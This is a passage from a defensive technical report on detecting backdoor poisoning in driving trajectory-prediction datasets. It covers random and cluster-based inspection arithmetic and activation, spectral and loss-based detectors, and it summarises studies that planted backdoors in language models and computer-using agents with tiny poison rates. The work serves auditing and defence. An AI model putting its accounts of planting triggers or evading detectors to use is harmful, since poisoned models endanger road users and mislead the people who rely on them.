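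The average and spread of the end points may be enough to describe each set of paths. Messaoud and colleagues plotted one randomly chosen scene for each of two models trained with 30% poisoning. For the braking response, the predicted paths were long and varied without the trigger, but short and close together with it. For the curve, the trigger made all the predictions turn towards the planted path. Two scenes are little evidence, but a sudden drop in spread is easy to measure and reflects a change across all the paths that the most likely path alone might not show. Predictions for a car waiting at a red light are also short and close together, so the auditor should compare the spread only among cars with similar initial speeds.

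## How many samples to inspect, with and without clustering

The simplest way to look for planted samples is to inspect samples at random. Clustering takes extra work, so it is only worthwhile if it leads to a planted sample in fewer inspections. A short formula gives the number of random inspections needed and shows when clustering requires fewer.

### Inspecting at random

Let p be the poisoning rate, and assume for now that the reviewer recognises every planted sample on sight. One random draw misses with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For at least a 99% chance of one hit, that probability must be 0.01 or lower:

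$$(1-p)^n\le 0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At a rate of 5%, the fraction is 89.8, so the auditor needs 90 draws. The table applies the formula to other rates. Its second column uses the nuScenes training set of 32,186 samples, and its last column assumes a reviewer spends two minutes on each scene.

| Poisoning rate | Planted samples | Random draws for a 99% chance | Reviewing time |
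|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9,656 | 13 | 26 minutes |
| 10% | 3,219 | 44 | 1.5 hours |
| 5% | 1,609 | 90 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 322 | 459 | 15 hours |
| 0.5% | 161 | 919 | 31 hours |
| 0.1% | 32 | 4,603 | 153 hours |

At low rates, the number of draws is about 4.6 divided by p, so a rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many draws. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset. It assumes sampling with replacement, so it slightly overstates the number of draws needed. At the lowest rate in the table, a reviewer who never opens the same sample twice needs about 4,300 draws instead of 4,603.

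The samples have to be random. The first 90 in a file may come from only a few recordings, and inspecting them would miss any tampering in the others.

Financial auditors use the same arithmetic and call it discovery sampling. Before looking at any payments, they decide what rate of fraud would be serious and what chance they want of seeing at least one fraudulent payment if fraud is that common. For a rate of 5%, a sample of 59 payments gives a 95% chance and a sample of 90 gives 99%. One fraudulent payment is enough to start an investigation. If all 90 are genuine, the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%, but can't rule out fraud. Likewise, if 1% of a driving dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 90 has a 40% chance of containing no poisoned data.

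### The same rule inside clusters

The nuScenes clustering experiment of December 2023 applied this rule to each k-means cluster separately, using the cluster's purity in place of p. At 50% purity, seven draws are enough, because the probability that they all miss is 0.008, compared with 0.016 for six. At 90% purity, two are enough, because the probability that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1, or exactly 0.01. The reported total for all clusters was fewer than 200 draws at a poisoning rate of 5%.

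If 5% of the samples are planted, random inspection needs only 90 draws for a 99% chance of finding at least one. The "below 200" figure for clustering is an upper limit, so some choices of k may have required fewer than 90 draws, but the limit is not evidence of an advantage. At the same 5% rate, 200 random draws would find ten planted samples on average. They would also give a 99% chance of finding at least one at any rate down to about 2.3%.

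Even a clustering that doesn't separate the planted paths from the rest of the data can require fewer than 200 draws. If k-means splits the data into two clusters and the planted paths are spread evenly, each cluster has a purity of 5% and needs 90 draws, for a total of 180. Fewer clusters required less viewing in the experiment, but inspecting a single cluster that contains the whole dataset is the same as random inspection.

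The total is also larger than an auditor needs to learn whether the data are poisoned. It allows for a 99% chance of finding a planted sample in each cluster, but one planted sample anywhere is enough to show poisoning. An auditor who knew the purities could start with the purest cluster and would often finish after two to seven draws. However, the 2023 paper does not state how it counted clusters without planted samples, where no number of draws can find one. An auditor cannot recognise those clusters in advance and would spend time on them too.

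### The reversal of April 2024

The statement that clustering does not beat random inspection appears only in the abstract of the April 2024 conference version. Messaoud and colleagues say the same there of two other defences: checking for paths that leave the road, and masking, which hides some of the agents' past movement during training.

That version contains no defence experiments, although its set-up section mentions a later evaluation of defences. Its conclusion still lists clustering as a way to reduce the number of samples a person must inspect, which contradicts the abstract. The text also has a placeholder for a missing reference, which suggests that the revision was incomplete and the conclusion was not updated.

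The researchers therefore published no data or explanation for their new conclusion. The comparison between 90 and 200 justifies withdrawing the earlier claim, and it may have changed their minds. But it doesn't show that clustering can never help, because the result depends on the poisoning rate, the number of clusters and the purity of the best cluster.

### When clustering needs fewer inspections

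An auditor who does not know which cluster matters can inspect the same number of samples from each. If the richest cluster has purity q, the number of draws per cluster is

$$m=\left\lceil\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-q)}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With k clusters the total is k × m, and clustering saves work only if this is lower than the random count n. At 50% purity, 7k must be below 90 when the poisoning rate is 5%, which allows at most 12 clusters. At a rate of 0.5%, 7k must be below 919, which allows 131. The next table gives the largest number of clusters that still saves work.

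| Purity of the richest cluster | Draws per cluster | Most clusters at a 5% rate | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 44 | 229 | 459 |
| 50% | 7 | 12 | 65 | 131 |
| 20% | 21 | 4 | 21 | 43 |
| 10% | 44 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

With too few clusters, none can be very pure. If k-means divides the data into five equal clusters, each holds 20% of the samples. At a poisoning rate of 5%, even a cluster that contained every planted sample would be only 25% pure. Reaching 50% purity takes at least ten equal clusters, so the useful range at that purity is 10 to 12 clusters. The best result in that range is 70 inspections instead of 90, which hardly justifies the effort of clustering.

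Clustering reduces the number of inspections much more when the planted paths form a small, distinct cluster and the rest of the data stays in a moderate number of larger ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 paths (0.5%) are planted and k-means produces 50 clusters. One cluster has 80 members, 40 of them planted, and the other ten planted paths are scattered. Drawing seven paths from each cluster takes 350 inspections, and the seven from the small cluster alone give a 99% chance of finding a planted path. Random inspection needs 919 for the same chance. If the auditor had chosen 200 clusters and the small one had stayed intact, this method would have taken 1,400 inspections, more than random inspection.

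How well equal draws work also depends on where the planted paths end up. Suppose instead that all 50 fall into a cluster of 2,000 ordinary paths. Its purity is 2.5%, and seven draws from it find a planted path only 16% of the time. If the auditor inspected 350 paths at random instead, the chance would be 83%. Equal draws do badly here because they examine a tiny fraction of the largest clusters.

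The safer method is to draw from each cluster in proportion to its size. Apart from rounding, this never gives a lower chance of a hit than the same number of random draws. Two equal clusters illustrate the reason. If one has 10% purity and the other none, the overall rate is 5%, and 45 draws from each miss with probability 0.9⁴⁵, or 0.0087. Ninety random draws miss slightly more often, with probability 0.0099. The gain comes from guaranteeing that the poisoned half of the data gets its full share of the draws. In general, with w as a cluster's share of the data,

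$$\sum_i w_i\ln(1-q_i)\;\le\;\ln\Big(1-\sum_i w_i q_i\Big)=\ln(1-p)$$

The left side, multiplied by the number of draws, is the logarithm of the chance that proportional draws all miss. The right side, multiplied the same way, is the logarithm for random draws. The two are equal only if every cluster has the same purity. In the example with the small planted cluster, proportional draws reduce the number of inspections from 919 to about 700. Equal draws save more when the clustering succeeds, but using proportional draws adds almost no inspections when it fails.

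### When the purity is unknown

The researchers used counts of planted paths, which an auditor does not have. *SCR* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned images, assumes that the defender, like an auditor, does not know whether the data are poisoned, at what rate, with which kind of attack or towards which response. The defender can therefore only estimate the purity of a cluster by inspecting samples. The first planted sample found gives some idea of the purity, but by then the auditor already knows that the dataset is poisoned.

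Drawing seven samples per cluster therefore assumes that at least half of the richest cluster is planted. If its purity is only 20%, seven draws from it have a 79% chance of including a planted sample, and at 10% the chance is 52%. Planted samples in other clusters raise the overall chance somewhat, but the auditor cannot rely on them. In the example with 10,000 paths and 50 clusters, a purity of 20% would require 21 draws per cluster, or 1,050 in total, compared with 919 random draws. Clustering with equal draws takes fewer draws than random sampling there only if the purity is at least about 23%.

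An auditor can roughly estimate the purity by repeating the researchers' procedure on a copy of the data. The auditor slows down a few hundred recorded futures with a simple formula, runs the clustering and counts how many altered paths land in each cluster. The estimate applies only to that kind of response. A real attacker may have chosen one that blends in better, in which case the true purity would be lower.

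Combining the two methods avoids having to guess the purity. The auditor first inspects seven samples from each of the ten most suspicious clusters. If these 70 inspections find nothing, the auditor then inspects 919 samples drawn at random. In the worst case, this takes about 8% more work than random inspection alone and still gives a 99% chance of detecting a poisoning rate of 0.5%. In the best case, the search ends within the first hour or two. The 99% chance depends only on the random draws, so it holds even if the clusters are ranked badly.

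### When reviewers miss planted samples

Planted braking can look like ordinary braking, so a reviewer will probably miss some of it. If the reviewer recognises a share r of the planted samples, each random draw succeeds with probability p × r instead of p:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-pr)}$$

At a 5% poisoning rate, a reviewer who recognises half of the poisoned samples needs 182 random draws instead of 90. Inside clusters, q × r replaces q, and the effect can be much larger.

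| Samples inspected | Draws if the reviewer recognises all | Draws if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.5% poisoned | 919 | 1,840 |
| Random, 5% poisoned | 90 | 182 |
| Cluster with 50% purity | 7 | 17 |
| Cluster with 90% purity | 2 | 8 |

If a reviewer recognises only half of the planted samples, the number of inspections needed roughly doubles for random draws but quadruples for draws from the purest cluster. Two draws from that cluster almost always include a planted sample, but 30% of the time the reviewer recognises none. Clustering therefore saves work in fewer cases. At a poisoning rate of 5% and a purity of 90%, the largest useful number of clusters falls from 44 to 22. In the example with the small planted cluster, clustering still takes only 850 inspections, compared with 1,840 without it.

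If the aim is only to find one planted sample, two reviewers should take fewer viewings by dividing the samples than by both checking every one. If 5% of the samples are planted and each reviewer independently recognises half of the planted samples they see, the two together recognise 75% of those they both check. They then need to check 121 samples, which takes 242 viewings. Dividing the samples between them reduces this to 182 viewings.

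These figures assume that a reviewer has the same chance of noticing each planted sample, regardless of whether they noticed the others. In practice, a single formula may have produced all the planted paths, and a reviewer who mistakes one for normal driving may mistake them all, in which case drawing more samples will not help. Viewing similar paths side by side may help, because a reviewer can notice repetition that no single path reveals. The figures leave out this advantage of clustering, and no experiment on driving data appears to have measured it.

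### Which poisoning rate to plan for

The number of samples to inspect depends mostly on the lowest poisoning rate the auditor wants to detect. A sensible choice is the lowest rate at which an attack is likely to work, but the experiments on trajectory prediction do not establish that rate. Messaoud and colleagues tested nothing below 5%. Neither did *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023), whose attack worked at 5% on all four models in the comparison.

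Experiments on other parts of the driving system used a wider range of poisoning rates. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* covers rates from 10% to 40% for agents that control the car directly. Triggers that involved more vehicles needed higher rates, and higher rates made the agents drive worse even without the trigger, which would make the tampering easier to notice. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, poisoned a model that predicts the next camera images from nuScenes recordings. In tests with the trigger, the model produced the attacker's chosen prediction 86.2% of the time at a 2.5% poisoning rate and 92.5% of the time at 5%, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean data. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, used the lowest rate. They poisoned 0.5% of the training data for a system that detects objects in lidar data, and 73%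 of their attempts succeeded.

None of these systems predicts the paths of other road users, so the figures do not apply directly, but they make it risky to treat 5% as a minimum. An auditor who plans for 2.5% needs 182 random draws, and one who plans for 0.5% needs 919, which takes about four working days at two minutes per scene. At 0.5%, unlike at 5%, a good clustering can save several hundred inspections.

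Research on language models has found that far lower poisoning rates can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish, but 100 were not. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

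In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that operate a computer by typing commands. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, their largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a different type of trigger and 0.0005% of the text poisoned, the backdoor still had a weak effect, on 1.4% of prompts, though this result comes from a single training run.

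A backdoor can grow stronger as the poisoning rate falls. *Homeopathic Learning (2026)* fine-tuned language models to answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. Adding clean examples while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed strengthened the backdoor. In one model, the share of German answers rose from zero without clean data to 98.7% with the largest amount. In another model, with the total number of examples held constant, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and vanished when all of them were. The model apparently needed the clean examples to learn to answer in German only for that name.

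If driving models behaved in the same way, mixing suspect recordings with trusted ones would be a bad precaution. It could lower the poisoning rate from 5% to 1% without weakening the backdoor, and raise the number of random draws needed for a 99% chance of finding a poisoned sample from 90 to 459. It is better to inspect each supplier's data before merging them. If one untrusted supplier provides a tenth of the dataset and has poisoned 5% of its share, the overall rate is 0.5%. A 99% chance of finding a poisoned sample then takes 919 random draws from the whole dataset but only 90 from that supplier's part.

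The figures for language models may not apply to driving. A trigger in text can be an exact string that rarely occurs elsewhere, whereas a braking car looks slightly different each time and also appears in clean recordings, where it contradicts the planted link. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a fixed number of planted paths is enough to create a backdoor regardless of the size of the driving dataset.

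The possibility matters most for large datasets. In the nuScenes training set, 250 planted samples would be 0.8% of the total, and random inspection would need 591 draws. In a collection of ten million samples, they would be 0.0025%, and random inspection would need about 184,000 draws, too many for a team to review. Drawing equally from each cluster would need fewer inspections if at least half of one cluster were planted and there were no more than about 26,000 clusters. But with 10,000 clusters, seven draws from each would still come to 70,000 inspections. At that scale, clustering is practical only if the auditor can also rank the clusters and inspect the right one early.

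## Clustering what happens inside the network

Clusters of similar paths are hard to rank because a planted stop can have the same shape as a genuine one. The two may still differ in their activations, the values the network computes from the scene before it produces a path, because these depend on whatever in the scene made the model predict a stop. Researchers have clustered activations to find poisoned samples since 2018, and have also grouped samples by how they affect training. They developed most of these methods for image classifiers, which differ from trajectory predictors in ways that matter to an auditor.

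### Why the internal traces may differ

Suppose a backdoored classifier classifies stop signs that have a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. A genuine speed-limit sign gets the same label for a different reason. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference should be visible in the activations. The network detects speed-limit-sign features in the genuine sign, but stop-sign features and the sticker in the poisoned one.

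The same reasoning applies to driving. In a clean scene, the target agent stops because the light ahead is red. In a poisoned scene, the recorded future also shows it stopping, but the only thing that predicts the stop is a car braking behind it. A model that has learned to predict a stop from either cue reacts to the red light in the first scene and the braking car in the second.

The output layer maps both sets of activations to nearly the same path, but the activations can still differ. If the last hidden layer has 128 neurons and the path's 24 coordinates are weighted sums of their activations, the activations can change in at least 104 independent directions without changing the path. Information about the cause of the stop can remain in those directions, although training doesn't require it.

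The trace also depends on the model having learned the backdoor. If the trigger was too hard to learn, the activations may contain no trace of it, even though the planted samples are still in the dataset and could affect another model. Clustering the recorded futures does not depend on whether the model learned the backdoor.

### Activation Clustering, step by step

Chen and colleagues turned their argument into a procedure called Activation Clustering:

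1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer. On handwritten digits, this layer alone gave better detection than several layers together.
3. Separate the samples by label and treat each class on its own.
4. Reduce each list of activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are very many dimensions. The researchers used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
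5. Run k-means with k = 2 on each class.

K-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the auditor still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest check is to compare their sizes. In the experiments, k-means put poisoned and genuine samples in different clusters more than 99% of the time, so a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. Clean classes usually split more evenly.

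Another check is the silhouette score, which is high when two clusters fit the activations well. A high score makes the class suspicious. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

The most computationally intensive check is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the removed samples. Let l be the number of samples it assigns to their given label and m the number it assigns to the most common other class. A ratio l/m below 1 suggests poison, because a model trained without the relabelled stop signs should classify them as stop signs but should still label most genuine speed-limit signs correctly.

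The traffic-sign test used LISA, a dataset of video frames recorded from a moving car. The researchers cut out the signs, scaled them to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted them into five classes. They then added an image of a sticky note to some stop signs and relabelled these as speed limits. When poisoned images made up 15% or 33% of the class, the method separated them from the genuine ones with 100% accuracy. At 10% or less, the researchers could not get the model to learn the backdoor, so the test doesn't show how well the method works at those rates.

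In a harder version, they poisoned the warning signs with images of both stop signs and speed limit signs. Warning signs are a mixed class that includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and dips in the road. Accuracy was again 100%. The table shows how the three checks performed on each class, with and without poison.

| Class | Share poisoned | Cluster sizes, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean | Retraining ratio, poisoned / clean |
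|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 15% | 85–15 / 63–37 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 30% | 71–29 / 55–45 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |

The silhouette score barely distinguished poisoned speed limit signs from clean ones and did not distinguish the warning signs at all. Cluster size worked better, but two clean classes of handwritten digits split 70 to 30, almost exactly like the poisoned warning signs. Only retraining clearly distinguished poisoned from clean classes in every case, and Chen and colleagues recommended it.

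They also tried clustering the raw digit images. With 10% of each class poisoned, accuracy was 58.6%, compared with nearly 100% for activations. The poison was therefore much easier to separate in the trained network's activations than in the raw images, at least for a trigger as simple as a few inverted pixels.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examined activations one class at a time, but they scored each sample instead of splitting the class in two. Their method subtracts the class mean from the activations, finds the direction v along which they vary most, and computes

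$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where h is a sample's list of activations and h̄ the class mean. If the poisoned samples lie far from the clean ones, the gap between the two groups accounts for most of the variation, so v points roughly from one group to the other. The smaller group is farther from the mean and gets the higher scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as they think could be poisoned, and retrains the model.

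For example, suppose the clean samples lie at 0 along v and the poisoned ones at 10. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the mean is 0.5, so clean samples score 0.25 and poisoned ones 90.25. If half the class is poisoned, the mean is 5 and every sample scores 25. Ranking by score then cannot separate the two groups, although they are still 10 apart.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the groups are far enough apart:

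$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here μ is a group's mean, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the means must be about 7.7σ apart, and if 1% is poisoned, about 24.5σ. The researchers did not try to find the smallest workable constant, so smaller gaps may be enough in practice. But the formula shows why a few poisoned samples in a varied class are hard to find.

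They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. In many runs, one round of removal eliminated all the poisoned images. In one run, 57 of the 250 remained, but after retraining the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class to increase the natural variation.

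A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer objected that the researchers had not tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the algorithm. This is a serious concern for driving data because nuScenes contains many kinds of rare behaviour with only a few examples of each, rather than two large groups such as cats and dogs. A handful of U-turns could have very unusual activations and rank above the planted samples.

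### Grouping samples by what they teach the model

Incompatibility clustering compares samples by their effect on training. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) defines two sets of samples as incompatible if training on one does not improve the model's performance on the other. For example, training on stop signs relabelled as speed limits should not help a model classify ordinary signs.

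To make this precise, they train a model on a random fraction α of the samples, typically a quarter or a half, and measure its error on the whole of set S. Let e(S) be the expected error if the training samples come only from S, and e(S | T) the error if they come from S and T together. T is incompatible with S if

$$e(S)\;\le\;e(S\mid T)$$

Comparing every possible pair of sets would take too long, so the algorithm approximates the result. It trains a model on a random subset, measures the loss on the full dataset and keeps the samples with the lowest loss. It repeats this, keeping fewer samples each time, until it has a group that the model can learn well by training on only part of it. The algorithm sets this group aside and starts again with the remaining data.

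Finally, the algorithm trains a model on each group and tests it on all the others. A model votes for a group if it classifies more than half of that group's samples correctly, and models trained on larger groups have more votes. The algorithm removes groups that do not get a majority.

Jin and colleagues tested the defence on 165 combinations of attack, class and trigger, and it reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% in 134 of them. For traffic signs, it did so in 39 of 48. The defence was weaker against heavy poisoning, succeeding in 50 of 55 cases with 5% poison but in only 36 of 55 with 20%. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, while the best of three older defences, which included Activation Clustering and spectral signatures, succeeded in five.

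In principle, the method could use errors in metres instead of classification errors. An auditor would have to define a correct prediction for the vote, perhaps an ADE below two metres. But the vote could also remove rare driving such as U-turns. Models trained on large groups of cars driving straight would not learn to predict U-turns, so they would vote to remove them.

### How losses and gradients change during training

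In research on poisoned data, a "training trajectory" usually means how a sample's loss changes during training, not a vehicle's path. A patch in the corner of an image is easier to learn than the shape of a dog, so the loss on poisoned images often falls early. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that Li and colleagues observed this mainly in early training and did not consider different types of attack.

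Several defences use this head start. Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside samples with unusually low loss in the first epochs (passes through the training data) and later makes the model unlearn them. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes later versions that refine the split between clean and poisoned samples as training continues.

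Some clean samples end up with losses as low as those of poisoned ones, so a single cut-off can't fully separate the two. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) therefore works in rounds. It keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains a higher share of poison, and retrains the model on that half. Unlearning the other half separates clean and poisoned samples further. An auditor could stop after a round or two and inspect the samples with the lowest loss.

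Clustering the full loss curves uses more information than clustering the loss at one moment. The invented example below gives a model's prediction error, in metres, on four training samples as training proceeds.

| Sample | After 1 epoch | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady driving | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop at a red light | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Planted stop | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
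| U-turn | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

After ten epochs, the model's error on the planted stop is the same as on the red-light stop, and after 20 it is similar to the error on steady driving. Only the planted stop's error stays level at first and then drops suddenly, when the model learns that the braking car behind predicts the stop. If the error on hundreds of samples drops at the same time, clustering should group them.

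In this example, the model learns the planted sample late. This seems plausible for driving, since a manoeuvre by another car looks slightly different each time and is harder to learn than driving straight on. If so, an auditor who collected the samples with the lowest early loss would get mostly steady driving. It is safer to cluster the curves without assuming that the model learns poisoned samples first. This takes little compute, since 20 epochs of the nuScenes training set produce only about 644,000 loss values. Because single curves are noisy, the auditor should average them over several training runs.

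Gradients contain more detail than losses. A sample's gradient shows how its loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. Samples that teach the model the same link should have similar gradients. If the model minimises squared error and its output layer is a weighted sum with weights W, the gradient for that layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=2\,(\hat y-y)\,h^{\top}$$

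where ŷ is the predicted path, y the recorded one and h the list of activations. The gradient therefore combines the direction of the error with the internal trace. For 24 coordinates and 128 neurons, it has 3,072 entries, whereas the gradient of the whole network can have millions. Once the model has learned a sample, ŷ − y is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes, so the auditor has to record gradients during training.

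At the 2025 NDSS security conference, Gao and colleagues presented what appears to be the most recent detector based on loss curves. The large comparison of detectors in *SCR* cites their work without testing it, but does test AGPD, which uses gradients with respect to activations. On CIFAR-10, AGPD found more than 95% of the poisoned images for eight of twelve attacks and none for three others.

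### How the methods compare in 2025 and 2026

Activation Clustering and spectral signatures are still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), for example, runs both and treats a sample as suspicious if either one flags it. Recent tests show that these methods can fail even against simple attacks.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger. Tamang ignored any cluster that held more than 35% of its class, to avoid false alarms in clean classes. The results are averages of five training runs. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

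| Share of dataset poisoned | Poisoned share of the target class | Poison found by Activation Clustering | AUROC of spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

With 10% of the dataset poisoned, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, but Activation Clustering flagged nothing. If p is the poisoned share of the dataset and q is the target class's original share, poisoned samples make up p/(q + p) of the class after poisoning. Each CIFAR-10 class holds 10% of the data, so half of the target class was poisoned, and both clusters were probably too large to be flagged under the 35% limit.

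Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures also failed, but the scoring formula suggests a reason. When half the class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned samples are equally far from the mean and get similar scores. Part of the fall in AUROC comes from the way Tamang ranked samples within each class. At 10% poisoning, even a perfect ranking would have an AUROC of about 0.78.

Activation Clustering also raised false alarms on clean data, flagging 3.46% and 3.00% of the images in two of five runs and none in the other three. A 3% false-alarm rate on the nuScenes training set would mean almost 1,000 scenes to inspect. The auditor could not tell from one run whether the alarms were real, so it makes sense to train several models and look for clusters that recur.

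Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared defences in more than 3,000 experiments. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at a poisoning rate of 5%, the trigger still worked 79.6% of the time after filtering with spectral signatures and 80.0% after incompatibility clustering, averaged over several attacks and models. The researchers used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that they probably underestimated some defences, which may explain part of the contrast with the good results of Jin and colleagues. Incompatibility clustering also failed to finish within ten hours in some configurations.

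The large number of classes may also have contributed. Each CIFAR-100 class holds 1% of the data, so if an attacker relabels 5% of the dataset as one class, 83% of that class is poisoned. A method that treats the smaller group as suspicious would then flag the clean images.

*SCR* compares eight newer detectors on twelve attacks and three image datasets. On every dataset, each detector missed more than a fifth of the poisoned samples for at least one attack. One of the eight, SPECTRE, is a successor to spectral signatures. It found only 86% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 66% on each of the other two datasets, even though the researchers supplied the target class and the number of poisoned samples.

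The detector that gives the study its name found more than 99.5% on average, with fewer than 2% false alarms. It requires 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect image, it finds the mixture of trusted images of the same class whose activations are most similar, and subtracts it:

$$r_i=h_i-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,h_j^{\text{trusted}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1$$

The remainder r is the part of the activations that clean examples do not explain. The detector then looks for a direction that many remainders share. When the researchers used only the size of each remainder, the detection rate fell to between 16% and 70%, depending on the dataset.

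### What changes when the output is a path

Activation Clustering relies on class labels, which paths do not have. An auditor who skips the third step and runs k-means with k = 2 on the whole dataset may only separate moving cars from stationary ones.

Natural variation is also a bigger problem for a trajectory predictor. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The method was still 99.9% accurate, which they attributed to the network not learning to separate a 7 from an 8 because it never had to. A trajectory predictor has to distinguish a car that stops after 20 metres from one that stops after 25. Its activations vary a great deal even among similar manoeuvres, which can hide the difference between planted and genuine stops.

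*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, which introduced the detector DRMGuard, identifies another difference. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so a few neurons can decide the result if they raise one score far enough. A model that outputs numbers has no such step. Each output is

$$y_j=w_j\cdot h+b_j=\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha_j+b_j$$

where w and b are the weights and offset of output j, and α is the angle between the weights and the activations. Every neuron contributes to the sum, so the backdoor may involve the whole layer.

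This is a serious problem for defences that search for a few compromised neurons and disable them. It matters less for clustering, since k-means already compares all the activations. The study dealt with finished models for which the defender has no training data, and it did not test Activation Clustering.

In its measurements of models that estimate gaze direction or head position, the angles α varied much less when the trigger was present, with at most about 8% of the variance for clean images. The length of the activation vector was a less reliable sign and sometimes varied more with the trigger than without it. An auditor could therefore divide each vector by its length before clustering, so that only its direction affects the clusters.

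However, the attackers in those tests chose a single output for every image with the trigger, and identical outputs tend to make the angles similar. The braking that Messaoud and colleagues planted depends on the car's speed, so the angles would be more spread out. Genuine samples with the same output, such as cars waiting at a light, could also have similar angles. A tight cluster of directions is therefore a reason to inspect the scenes, but not proof that they are poisoned.

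### Grouping by manoeuvre first

In place of labels, the auditor can sort the samples by manoeuvre, assigning each recorded future to a broad group such as steady driving, braking, turning or standing still, and then cluster the activations within each group. The auditor should sort by the recorded future because that is what the model was trained to predict. The activations should come from a layer after the point where the model combines the target's movement with that of other agents, because the trigger may be in another car's behaviour.

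Suppose 500 of 10,000 samples are planted stops. There are also 1,500 genuine braking samples, of which 1,200 are ordinary stops and 300 are emergency stops for pedestrians. The braking group then has 2,000 members, a quarter of them planted. K-means with k = 2 could divide the group in several ways:

| Main difference between the clusters | Smaller cluster | Share of the braking group | Purity |
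|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the stop | 500 planted stops | 25% | 100% |
| Rare or common driving | 300 emergency stops | 15% | 0% |
| Initial speed | 900 fast cars, 225 of them planted | 45% | 25% |

The cluster of emergency stops contains 300 genuine samples and none of the 500 planted stops, but its size makes it look the most suspicious. An auditor who relied on size might therefore delete it and leave the planted stops in the data.

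Retraining, which worked best for traffic signs, does not solve this problem. A new model trained without the planted stops would predict that those cars drive on, so it would make large errors on them. But it would also make large errors on the emergency stops if the auditor left those out, because it would have no similar examples to learn from. The model can assign a relabelled stop sign to a class it knows, but it may predict ordinary driving for both rare and planted manoeuvres. The auditor has to look for a visible reason for the stop, such as a pedestrian.

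Cluster size can also be misleading when the planted group is large. If the dataset contained only 300 genuine braking samples, the 500 planted ones would make up 62.5% of the braking samples, and the smaller cluster would be the clean one. The auditor should therefore inspect samples from both clusters. Checking seven from each takes about half an hour.

Using more than two clusters helps, since ordinary, emergency and planted stops can then form separate clusters. The auditor can also reduce the effect of speed by clustering only cars with similar initial speeds. The groups should be broad and overlap slightly, because a planted curve may look like a lane change in one scene and a right turn in another. If the model outputs a single steering angle, the auditor can divide the range of angles into overlapping intervals. A planted response that depends on speed may still fall into several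 intervals.

With some trusted recordings, the auditor could adapt the subtraction used in *SCR*. For each suspect stop, they would find trusted scenes with a similar speed and path and subtract the best mixture of their activations. This should remove most of what speed and stopping distance explain. If the trusted scenes include red lights, queues and pedestrians, the remainder for a planted stop should mainly reflect the car braking behind. But if the trusted data contained no emergency stops, those would also leave a shared remainder.

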